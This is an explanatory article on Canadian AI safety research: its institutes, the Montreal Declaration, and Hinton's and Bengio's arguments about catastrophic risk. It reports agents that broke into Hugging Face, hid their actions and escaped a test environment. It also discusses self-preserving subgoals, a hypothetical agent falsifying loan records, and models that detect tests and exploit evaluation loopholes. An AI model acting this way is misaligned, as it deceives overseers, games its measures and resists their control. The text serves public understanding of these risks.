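# Canadian academic AI safety: Mila, LawZero, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute

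## The institutes, the people and the vocabulary

Canadian academic AI safety is research by professors, students and a few independent institutes in Canada on keeping artificial intelligence reliable, under human control and from causing serious harm. Most of it happens in Montreal and Toronto. Both cities were centres of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, before safety became a research subject there. Safety researchers therefore work largely inside institutions built for other purposes. The federal government funds much of the work and also runs a safety institute.

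### Seven organizations

Mila is a nonprofit machine learning research institute in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded it in 1993, and it now has more than 1,200 researchers and over 140 affiliated professors. Since 2017 it has been a partnership of the Université de Montréal and McGill University with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal.

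Its much younger Toronto counterpart, the Vector Institute, opened in March 2017 with money from the federal government, the province of Ontario and nearly 40 companies. It is an independent not-for-profit corporation with a volunteer board. It leaves admitting students and granting degrees to its partner universities, including the University of Toronto.

The University of Toronto's Department of Computer Science dates from the 1960s. Geoffrey Hinton's research group worked there, and the Toronto professors best known for safety research, including David Duvenaud, Roger Grosse and Sheila McIlraith, hold their posts there.

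The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society is also a unit of the University of Toronto, but it is a research centre rather than a teaching department. It was created with a 2019 gift from the couple it is named after (Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, *Gerald Schwartz & Heather Reisman*). It studies the ethical and social effects of technology, and its director, David Lie, is a computer security expert with a cross-appointment in law. According to the University of Toronto, the same C$100 million gift helped pay for a large building complex, the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus. The Vector Institute has its offices there, so a Schwartz Reisman address does not mean that someone works for the Schwartz Reisman Institute.

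LawZero is a nonprofit that Bengio leads in Montreal. He launched it in June 2025, after incubation at Mila, to build AI that is safe by design, meaning that its training should prevent dangerous goals from arising. LawZero (2026) announced in September 2026 that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to it.

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a charity that supports scholars in fields from the humanities to the life sciences. It dates from August 1981, according to its *Our Story*. CIFAR leads the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the federal program that began in 2017 and supports three national AI institutes: Mila, Vector and Amii in Edmonton. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI, lists the creation of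 the three institutes as an outcome of the strategy, though Bengio had started Mila 24 years before the strategy began.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, or CAISI, is the only government body of the seven. The federal government launched it in November 2024 inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry ministry. It has no large laboratory of its own. CIFAR runs a program that pays outside experts to do research for it, and the National Research Council, the government's research organization, carries out projects on official priorities. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised in June 2026 to expand the institute's capacity to evaluate AI models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses the same initials.

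### One professor, several posts

These organizations share many of their people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society's *Who We Are* lists several posts held by Roger Grosse, for example. He teaches computer science at the University of Toronto, where he is an associate professor, and he was one of Vector's founding members. Membership makes him part of Vector's research community but is not a second professorship, since Vector has no students or degrees of its own. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a federally funded research position that usually comes with an attachment to one of the three national institutes, and a Schwartz Reisman Chair for 2024 to 2029. He is also on the technical staff of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, where he works on the alignment team and studies how a model's training data shapes its behaviour.

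One person can hold several of these posts because each provides something different. The university gives a professor students and a permanent job, the institute gives colleagues and often computing power, and the chair gives research money. The company gives access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, which no Canadian university could afford to train. Such chairs are fairly common. Federal officials count more than 120 appointments since 2017, over 50 of them to researchers the program recruited from abroad.

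Duvenaud, who is also a Toronto professor, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and a founding member of Vector, spent a long sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Some researchers also have government roles. McIlraith, an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, sits on CAISI's Research Council. Lie and Duvenaud belong to the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which advises the government on, among other things, what CAISI should study.

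Adding up the institutes' headcounts and publication totals will overstate the size of the field, because one professor can appear in several of them. The field is small enough that some of the people who advise Ottawa on safety research also do that research, and some have worked for the companies whose models are being studied. These ties are hard to avoid while companies hold the best models, but they bear on how independent "academic" research is.

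### Hinton and Bengio

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton account for much of the attention that Canadian AI safety work receives. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and both helped create deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which today's AI systems use.

Geoffrey Hinton earned his doctorate in Edinburgh and made his career at the University of Toronto, where he is now professor emeritus. He helped introduce the backpropagation algorithm, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company from his Toronto laboratory, and he then also worked at Google. He resigned from Google in May 2023. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering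 how this impacts Google". He denied leaving to attack the company, which he thought had behaved very responsibly.

Since then he has been more a public advocate than a laboratory scientist. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, serves the Schwartz Reisman Institute as strategic adviser and co-founded the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, was the lecturer for the 2026 series, on 9 to 11 November, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *Renowned AI researcher Paul Christiano announced as 2026 lecturer* (2026). On 16 September 2026 Hinton addressed a closed briefing for US senators, and he told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

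Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, described the reasoning Hinton gave in an interview that month. If someone tells an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A much more intelligent one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and would reject that plan. Greater intelligence makes the system safer in this case, but a danger remains from subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system derives on its own because they help it achieve its goal. One subgoal is staying in operation, since a system can't complete its goal if someone switches it off. Another is taking control away from people, if they are slow or in the way. Hinton thinks that a more intelligent system would be safer if its main concern were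 human well-being, but that at present its main concern is whatever goal it has been given.

His evidence was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that choose and carry out actions to reach a goal) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents worked together and hid what they had done from the researchers. This supports the middle step of his argument, that systems can arrive at deception as a means to their goals. It is much weaker evidence for the last step, from deceiving a few researchers to displacing people in general. Hinton's remedy doesn't depend on that last step. He wants governments to have independent evaluators test models, and compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines. His tone had not softened by November, when he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI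 ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that companies were creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

Yoshua Bengio stayed in academia in Montreal, and LawZero describes him as the most cited living scientist. He turned to catastrophic risk in 2023 and has since worked on building an alternative kind of AI system as well as warning about the risk. He also advises governments. When Canada joined Britain in a fund for alignment research in July 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) listed him as a member of the fund's advisory board.

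Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's standing in Canada rests on more than their science. The federal AI strategy grew up around the research communities that they and Richard Sutton, an AI pioneer in Alberta, had built, and federal officials describe the three as "magnets" for the next generation of talent. Because the government presents them as founders of a national industry, it can't easily dismiss them as cranks.

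The government can fund safety researchers without agreeing with them. On 16 September 2026 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced the German and Canadian money for LawZero at a conference in Montreal. When asked there whether AI poses an existential risk, he said only that the government takes all the risks seriously, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). On the same panel Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticised people who put a figure such as ten per cent on the chance of human extinction, calling such figures a "gut vibe check" that misleads the public. Gomez is right that nobody has measured this probability, but Hinton's argument about subgoals does not depend on a number, so criticising the numbers does not refute it.

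### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

- 2017: The federal budget introduces the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy.
- March 2017: The Vector Institute opens in Toronto.
- December 2018: The Université de Montréal and its partners publish the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI.
- 2019: The Schwartz and Reisman gift allows the University of Toronto to establish the Schwartz Reisman Institute.
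- May 2023: Hinton leaves Google.
- November 2024: The federal government launches the Canadian AI Safety Institute.
- June 2025: Bengio launches LawZero.
- June 2026: Carney launches a new national strategy, AI for All.
- 16 September 2026: Canada and Germany commit up to C$300 million to LawZero.
- 13 October 2026: Canada and the United Kingdom renew their partnership on AI security.

### Responsible, trustworthy, aligned, catastrophic

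Four terms that recur in the institutes' documents have different meanings, though they sound interchangeable. It helps to compare them using one example, such as a bank that uses an AI system to screen loan applications.

Responsible AI is a tradition concerned with fairness, privacy, accountability and democratic say over AI systems in use today. People who work in it ask whether the bank's system refuses applicants from poor districts too often, who answers for a wrong refusal, and whether the public had a say in the bank's decision to use it.

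The institutes use "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term for systems that are reliable, fair, private, secure and explainable. It overlaps heavily with "responsible AI" but focuses on properties that engineers can test, such as whether a system gives stable answers, keeps applicants' records confidential, resists tampering and can give reasons for rejecting an application. A system might pass all these tests while the people subject to it still object that no machine should be making the decision.

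Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. The problem grows once the bank hands the work to an agent. If the bank tells the agent to reduce the number of overdue loans, for example, the agent might alter the records so that no loan appears overdue. That would follow the instruction literally but defeat its purpose, so it would be a failure of alignment even if the agent treated every applicant alike.

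Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, through misuse or loss of human control. The term refers to the size of the harm, which can have more than one cause, so it does not mean the same thing as misalignment. The bank's record-altering agent is misaligned, but the harm is limited to a quarter of poor results. In Hinton's example, Vladimir Putin gives an AI system a malicious goal. A powerful system that did exactly what such a user wanted would be aligned with that user and dangerous to everyone else.

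People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest, which can be misleading. The Vector Institute uses "trustworthy" to describe the quality of the AI products it helps hospitals and financial firms adopt. LawZero uses the word for Scientist AI, its proposed system, which would estimate how probable statements are and have no goals of its own. That use depends on the claim that a very capable system would have no hidden aims. Evidence that an AI system is trustworthy in one of these senses is therefore not evidence that it is trustworthy in the other.

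The meaning of "alignment" also shifts. When the federal government announced the fund with Britain, it described research to keep advanced systems transparent, predictable and responsive to human oversight. This goal differs somewhat from making systems do what users intend, since a system could do that and still be opaque to anyone trying to oversee it. "Security" has come into official use alongside "safety". The British counterpart of CAISI is the AI Security Institute, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) uses the word for information on frontier risks, model evaluations and technical standards.

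"Responsible" has the broadest meaning of these terms. In the December 2025 briefing, federal officials applied it to businesses' adoption of AI, the management of intellectual property and the government's own use of chatbots. Under the heading of responsible AI governance, they listed Mila's safety research program alongside UnBIAS, a Vector tool for reducing bias. The two address different problems, and money promised for "responsible AI" could fund either.

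## The Montreal Declaration and the responsible AI tradition

Montreal researchers were organizing around AI ethics several years before Bengio turned to catastrophic risk. The best-known result is the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles that the Université de Montréal published in December 2018. Bengio was on its scientific team along with philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, some of whom still lead responsible AI work in Quebec. The Declaration has no legal force, so its importance depends on how others have used it.

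### From seven values to ten principles

The university presented a first draft in November 2017, at a forum on the socially responsible development of AI. Experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI had proposed seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The organizers then consulted the public on the draft. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* reports 15 workshops over three months with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. In testimony to MPs reproduced on openparliament.ca, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, gave a broader count of more than 20 events over eight months, mostly in Quebec but also in Paris and Brussels, plus an online consultation. Some of the events were citizen cafés in public libraries.

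Each workshop began with an introduction to AI and its ethical problems. Tables of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, then discussed a story set in 2025 and turned their concerns into recommendations for Quebec. The stories dealt with education, health, smart cities, justice and work. Dilhac's team chose stories about the near future because they wanted citizens, not only experts, to reason through the dilemmas.

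In one of the health stories, an elderly woman called Soline lives at home with a robot, Vigilo, which tracks her dementia, prepares her pills and talks with her. Her family can look up every interaction at any time. Participants asked whether handing her care to a robot relieved the family and the medical staff of responsibility, and whether Soline wanted her family to know everything. The education story featured AlterEgo, a classroom assistant that detects learning disabilities. Participants at that table worried that a child would carry the resulting profile through every year of school. In a smart-city story, a couple's refrigerator, watches and phones pass data on their eating and sleep to their health insurer. The participants who discussed it wanted Quebec to overhaul its Consumer Protection Act.

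In all three stories the machine works roughly as its makers intended, and the problems concern who sees the data, who answers for mistakes and who profits. None involves a system that resists its operators, which LawZero exists to prevent, so participants had little reason to discuss that possibility.

The figure of 500 includes experts and stakeholders, and people who volunteer for a workshop on AI ethics are not a cross-section of Quebec. The drafters did change the text during the consultation, though. They dropped knowledge as a heading, replaced justice with equity, and added solidarity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development. The experts' original values therefore did not include prudence, the principle closest to today's safety research. The university launched the final version on 4 December 2018. In *The Montréal Declaration*, Bengio (2018) put attendance at the signing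 at about 500.

### The ten principles

Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has 62 numbered sub-principles under ten headings, and 35 policy recommendations accompany it. In plain terms, the ten principles are:

1. **Well-being:** AI should improve life for all sentient beings.
2. **Autonomy:** AI should give people more control over their lives, and nobody should use it to impose a way of living.
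3. **Privacy and intimacy:** People should control their personal data and have places where no system watches or scores them.
4. **Solidarity:** AI should strengthen relationships between people and generations, and should not replace people in work that depends on those relationships.
5. **Democratic participation:** People should be able to understand, debate and control the systems that make decisions about them.
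6. **Equity:** AI should help to reduce discrimination and inequality.
7. **Diversity and inclusion:** AI should not make everyone's opinions and habits alike, or trap people in a profile.
8. **Prudence:** Developers should anticipate harmful consequences and take steps to avoid them.
9. **Responsibility:** Human beings must answer for decisions, including any decision to kill.
10. **Sustainable development:** The hardware behind AI should use little energy, produce little waste and do little damage to ecosystems.

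The drafters did not rank the principles. They expected people to weigh them case by case. Dilhac told MPs, for example, that privacy might count for less when a hospital uses patients' data, but only if the use improves patients' health and each patient consents.

### A hospital triage tool

Suppose a public hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The prudence principle requires the supplier to test the software for reliability and security before selling it, without putting anyone's life in danger. The supplier could, for example, run the software on old records or alongside nurses who ignore its rankings. Public authorities must have access to the tests. If the hospital later finds that the software underrates heart attacks in women, it should publish the flaw so that hospitals elsewhere can check their own systems.

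The principle of democratic participation applies once the software is in use. A patient should know that a machine ranked her, and the hospital should be able to tell her which factors mattered most, in language she understands. The drafters' standard is the justification "we would demand of a human making the same kind of decision". That is sensible, since we don't expect a triage nurse to explain her decisions by describing her brain activity. The hospital must report errors to the authorities and to the patients affected. Citizens should also be able to debate the tool's settings, such as how much weight it gives to age.

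The Declaration requires that the system's creators be able to understand how it works, which is difficult if it is a large neural network. Because the hospital is public, everyone must also have access to the decision-making code, unless its misuse would be seriously dangerous. A supplier that regards its code as a trade secret would probably refuse to release it, and the Declaration offers no procedure for settling the dispute.

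The responsibility principle also leaves it unclear who would compensate a patient harmed by the software. It requires a human being to make the final decision if there is time, which there may not be in a crowded emergency department. If the software was reliable and staff used it as intended, the drafters thought it unreasonable to blame the people who built or used it. The patient would be owed an explanation, but only liability law or an insurance scheme could settle who compensates her.

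### Obvia, UNESCO and the Global Partnership

The institution most closely tied to the Declaration is Obvia, Quebec's observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology. Université Laval leads it, and Quebec's public research fund, the Fonds de recherche du Québec, funds it. The fund had already held a planning workshop in March 2018, so the observatory did not originate with the Declaration (Gouvernement du Québec, *Québec lays the groundwork for a world observatory on the social impacts*, 2018). But Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, expected the Declaration's principles to guide the observatory, according to the launch release, *Principles and recommendations for ethical development of AI* (2018).

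Obvia started work in 2019 with nearly 160 researchers and collaborators and C$1.5 million a year for five years, according to McGill University's *McGill participates in newly-launched coalition for responsible AI*. The fund has since committed C$15 million for 2023 to 2028, twice the original sum. More than 290 researchers now belong to the network. Obvia's director general, Lyse Langlois, was on the Declaration's scientific team. Christophe Abrassart, who ran the citizen workshops, helps lead Obvia's research on the environmental cost of digital technology.

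Its researchers have also put the Declaration to its clearest practical use in a grid of ethical questions based on the ten principles. Saba and Langlois (2025), in *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, explain that teams can use the grid to identify ethical problems at each stage of a system's life, from design to deployment. Obvia also leads the Quebec research committee that is applying UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which helps governments judge how prepared they are to carry out the agency's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

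In 2023 Mila and UNESCO published *Missing Links in AI Governance*, a collection of essays on neglected questions in the field. Mila also trains professionals in responsible AI through its TRAIL program, and some of Mila's research belongs to the same tradition. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes a fact-checking assistant for journalists that Mila professor Reihaneh Rabbany and her colleagues built, and mentions First Languages AI Reality, a Mila project on Indigenous languages. Mila would probably have done much of this without the Declaration, which is better understood as an early statement of the tradition than as the cause of these projects.

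The Montreal Declaration's influence on international policy is also hard to isolate. In May 2019 the Government of Canada published the *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a draft founding text under which participants would support AI that is "human-centric and grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity and innovation". The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France launched with other governments in June 2020 and which partnered with the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2024. The draft's wording is close to the Montreal Declaration's, but by 2019 many governments and professional bodies were using similar words.

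### What a signatory has to do

Any person or organization can sign the Declaration on its website. Signatories have no duty to report on compliance, and no inspector or complaints body checks it. The triage supplier could sign, refuse to show the health ministry its code, and remain a signatory. Even a long list of signatures would therefore be weak evidence of how companies behave.

Some sub-principles are precise enough for a legislator to copy. For example, a user should be able to tell easily whether a chatbot or a real person is answering, and public authorities must always have access to the code of algorithms, whether public or private. Others are too broad to enforce. No court could decide whether a product had helped to "eliminate relationships of domination between groups and people". *Co-Producing AI* (2025), a paper on involving the public throughout an AI system's life, lists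 the Declaration as an example of "high-level guidance", which fairly describes most of the text.

Quebec now has binding rules on some of the same subjects. In June 2024 its minister for cybersecurity and digital technology issued a statement of principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies. Unlike the Declaration, the statement has a means of enforcement, since the order lets the government verify whether public bodies respect the principles (Éditeur officiel du Québec, 2024). The minister replaced the text of the principles in December 2025. The province also requires public bodies to declare their AI projects, a measure it presented as a response to its innovation council's call for a public register (Gouvernement du Québec, 2024).

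How much Quebec took from the Declaration is uncertain. Officials knew of it, since the province's research fund had supported it, but the innovation council's report is the more direct source for the duty to declare projects. These rules bind only public bodies, so a private company that signed the Declaration in 2018 has no new obligations under them.

Guidance on AI procurement is still voluntary. In November 2026, IVADO (2026), a Montreal AI consortium where Bengio was scientific director in 2018, and two other organizations proposed 48 good practices for buying AI responsibly. A year earlier, Saba and Langlois had asked Ottawa to go further and write environmental criteria into public tenders, funding programs and technical standards.

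### Do voluntary principles keep the law away?

Critics of voluntary principles often call them "ethics washing". A company signs a public statement, gains a reputation for responsibility, and then tells legislators that the industry is already dealing with the problem. The company faces at most some embarrassment if it breaks the principles, and legislators pass a weaker law or pass it later. On this view, a declaration with no enforcement can be worse than none, because it makes regulation look less urgent.

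Companies had some presence in the drafting of the Declaration. Joëlle Pineau, a McGill professor on its scientific team, also directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal. The team had more than a dozen members, however, and most of the others were academics in philosophy, law and the social sciences.

The drafters replied that they had never meant the Declaration to replace legislation. Dilhac told MPs that it was not binding but was meant to guide standards, laws and regulation. He also said that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles instead of citizens and experts" and must leave the drafting of laws to parliaments. Bengio wrote in 2018 that the principles would form the basis of new rules and laws, and that governments would have to force businesses to use techniques that reduce discrimination.

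That answers the charge of bad faith, but it does not show that the approach works. Dilhac compared the Declaration to the Declaration of Helsinki, the code of ethics for medical research on human beings, which is also non-binding. Helsinki has influence because ethics committees and medical journals apply it. A researcher who ignores it may lose permission to run a trial or the chance to publish the results. No comparable body controls whether an AI company can reach its customers.

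Canada's experience does not prove the critics right either. The Declaration did not stop the federal government from proposing a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in 2022. The bill died when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025, and elections and party politics explain its end better than ethics statements do. Still, more than five years after the signing, the principles had not been fully turned into law. A report on responsibility published on the Déclaration de Montréal (2024) website concluded that the legal meaning of such notions still had to be worked out before anyone could apply them effectively.

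### The Declaration and its authors in 2025 and 2026

The federal strategy of June 2026 cites the Declaration once, alongside the Global Partnership, as proof that Canada "has led the world on AI governance before". The citation is in a chapter about alliances and exports, and the government does not commit itself to the Declaration's ten principles. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government promises to work on ways for Canadians to know when they are interacting with an AI system, which the Declaration called for in 2018.

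Obvia has had more success with Quebec legislation. According to Saba and Langlois, its researchers submitted a brief on the province's digital identity bill, and Langlois sat on the ministry's advisory committee. The legislature passed the bill in October 2025. This is Obvia's own account of its influence, but having experts comment on a particular bill while officials can still change it is a more ordinary route into law than a declaration. Obvia tried the same route again in July 2026, submitting recommendations on AI in public services to the Protecteur du citoyen, Quebec's ombudsman (Nantel and Poisson 2026, *Encadrer l’usage de l’IA dans les services publics*).

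The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a separate organization, revived its *State of AI Ethics Report* in November 2025 after a gap of more than three years and issued another volume in November 2026. In early December 2026, IVADO published recommendations on AI for companies' governing bodies.

The subject matter has also shifted. Obvia's yearly report on the effects of AI, *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), opens its ethics chapter with agents and the loss of human control. The chapter identifies misalignment as the central risk, citing research on agents that game the measure of their performance, and discusses Bengio's Scientist AI as a more controllable alternative. It also draws on his warning that a system without access to passwords could still breach security by persuading a person to reveal them.

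Their remedies go well beyond the Declaration's. They want clear rules, traceability, independent audits and sanctions for those who do not comply, and they ask whether governments should set capability thresholds above which nobody may develop or deploy certain agents. They also ask what part citizens should have in such decisions, the question behind the 2018 workshops. Obvia's authors discuss present harms and catastrophic risk in the same chapter, whereas researchers elsewhere often treat them as rival causes. On 10 September 2026 Sébastien Gambs, a computer scientist who had served on the Declaration's scientific team, appeared on Radio-Canada in a segment whose title asked whether artificial intelligence would kill us all.

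## How Mila turned toward catastrophic risk

When Yoshua Bengio helped write the Montreal Declaration, he thought AI as capable as people was decades or even centuries away. He changed his mind in the first half of 2023. Mila, which he founded, also changed, but later and much less than he did.

### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

Bengio knew the arguments about loss of control well before he acted on them. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay, he recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book warning about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. He followed the reasoning but saw no need to change his own research. Human-level AI seemed so distant that any safety measures would be guesswork, and he expected society to enjoy large benefits long before it faced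 the dangers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it handled language. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was better at reasoning. For years he had believed that neural networks had something like intuition but lacked deliberate reasoning, and he was working on new methods to supply it. OpenAI now seemed to have closed part of that gap mainly with more computing power and data. If so, a few methods like his own might close the rest.

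He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Two months earlier he had put the same range at 95 per cent, so these figures are best read as rough statements of belief. He had also noticed how easily people could turn a harmless chatbot to malicious ends with a little extra training, or just different instructions. Auto-GPT, a program built on OpenAI's models, had already turned a dialogue system into an agent that acted on the internet.

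Bengio later gave a harsher account of himself. In October 2026, he published a letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in the online publication Transformer. He wrote that for years he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he had to believe to keep doing work he loved. He had told himself that if the risks were real they were remote, and that other people would find the fixes in time. Worry about his children and grandchildren helped him stop thinking this way.

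Bengio's candid confession is evidence about him, not about AI, since a comfortable belief can also be true. His present view is open to the same suspicion, because he now leads an organization that exists in response to the danger, and the letter invites readers to work on the problem with groups like his. He conceded part of this in 2023, when he wrote that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking. His argument therefore has to be judged separately from his sincerity.

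### The argument

Bengio wrote it out in May 2023, almost in the form of a proof, with numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. In Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a "potentially rogue AI" is an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. **Machines may exceed human ability.** Brains are biological machines, so an artificial machine should be able to do what they do. A computer that learned as well as a person would also have advantages that no person has. It could copy itself, pool what all the copies had learned and read the whole internet.
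2. **Goal-seeking systems tend to preserve themselves.** This is the point about subgoals that Hinton also makes: staying switched on and gaining control help with almost any goal.
3. **Nobody can yet ensure that such a system's goals are acceptable.** Developers train a model and then see how it behaves. They do not write its goals into it directly.

It follows that someone could build a rogue AI once people know how to build a superintelligent one. Bengio does not claim that anyone will, but he describes several ways it could happen. The simplest does not depend on the premise about self-preservation. A person moved by hatred or psychosis could tell a capable system to kill people. Such a system would be easier to obtain than a nuclear weapon because anyone can copy software.

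Competition provides another route, because companies and armies that give their systems more autonomy may get better results, and others will then copy them. Bengio also worries about "wireheading", a term from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain until it starves. An AI system that found a way to control its own reward might put keeping that control above its makers' wishes, including any wish to switch it off. He compares this to corporations. Society wants useful goods and services but tells companies to make a profit within the law, and some lobby to change the law.

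One of Bengio's examples is an AI system that tries to fix climate change by designing a virus to reduce the human population. Hinton gave a similar example in 2026, in which a sufficiently intelligent system would realize that people didn't want this. Bengio had already argued in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023) that a system may understand what people want and still not do it, so greater intelligence would prevent misunderstandings but wouldn't correct a goal that training got wrong.

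The FAQ also offers a way to put numbers on the argument. Bengio asks experts to estimate four probabilities, assuming that laws and society stay roughly as they are:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if A is true, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if A is true, someone will make such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
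- **D:** even then, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Someone who put A, B and C at 50 per cent each and D at 80 per cent would get 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5 per cent. With D at 98 per cent, the answer would fall to 0.75 per cent. Changing B or C makes much less difference once either is fairly likely, and with billions of people it is hard to be sure that nobody would do such a thing. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how soon the technology will arrive and whether society could defend itself.

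In 2023 the premise that drew the most objections was that machines would exceed human ability, or at least that they would do so soon. The first three questions in Bengio's FAQ are about it. Recent progress has made that premise harder to dispute, and few people claim to have a method that guarantees a superintelligent system's goals. The most disputed premise now is probably that such a system would try to preserve itself. One can accept that a perfectly rational goal-seeker would resist being switched off and still doubt that a trained neural network is one, or that its subgoals would be strong enough to threaten humanity. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio replies that some people might give a system the goal of self-preservation on purpose, and that researchers had already detected inclinations toward it in existing models.

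The other serious objection is that people would have equally capable AI systems to defend them against a rogue one. Bengio thinks the attacker may have the advantage, because it could develop a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once while the defenders were still looking for a cure. Human attackers have mostly avoided biological weapons because the disease might infect them too, a risk a machine would not face. This is a good reason not to rely on defence, but it does not establish how likely defence is to fail. P(D) is still a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

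### Two statements and an international report

Bengio's public campaign began with two open statements. In March 2023 he was the lead signatory of a letter asking companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, so that researchers could develop safety protocols. At least 1,000 technology leaders and AI experts supported the call, according to Mannie (2023), but the companies ignored it. The second statement, in May 2023, was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed first, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies, the newsletter Obsolete reported. The May statement attracted more prominent signatories, partly because it didn't ask them to take any specific action.

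Governments gave Bengio a more formal role after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They wanted a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and he has chaired the work from the start. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

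The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" effects on jobs and human autonomy. The evidence is strongest for malicious use. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

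The writers made more cautious claims about loss of control than their chair usually does. They defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that testing had become less reliable, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Most risk management was still voluntary, although 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

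The evidence in the report stops in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That breach does not meet the report's definition of loss of control, since OpenAI was able to disclose it, but it supports the warning about testing because the agents escaped from a test environment. The report is a better guide than Bengio's speeches to what experts agree on, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views.

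### What changed at Mila

Mila employees do much of the work behind the international report, which synthesizes existing research rather than presenting new experiments. Five of the 14 people in its secretariat come from Mila and the rest from Britain's AI Security Institute. Sören Mindermann of Mila was scientific adviser to the chair, and Shalaleh Rismani, also of Mila, was one of four core writers.

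The change is harder to measure inside the institute. Mila used to describe its AI for Humanity team as specialists in AI ethics and governance, in the tradition of the Montreal Declaration. By December 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada was citing "Safe AI for Humanity" as Mila's example of safety research. Mila's web page *Responsible AI* lists work on aligning and controlling AI systems beside projects on human trafficking, modern slavery and sexist bias in text. Its *Impact Report 2024-2025* lists AI safety first among the year's breakthroughs, ahead of climate, health care and biodiversity. These are the institute's descriptions of itself, and the order of the list doesn't show how much Mila spends on safety.

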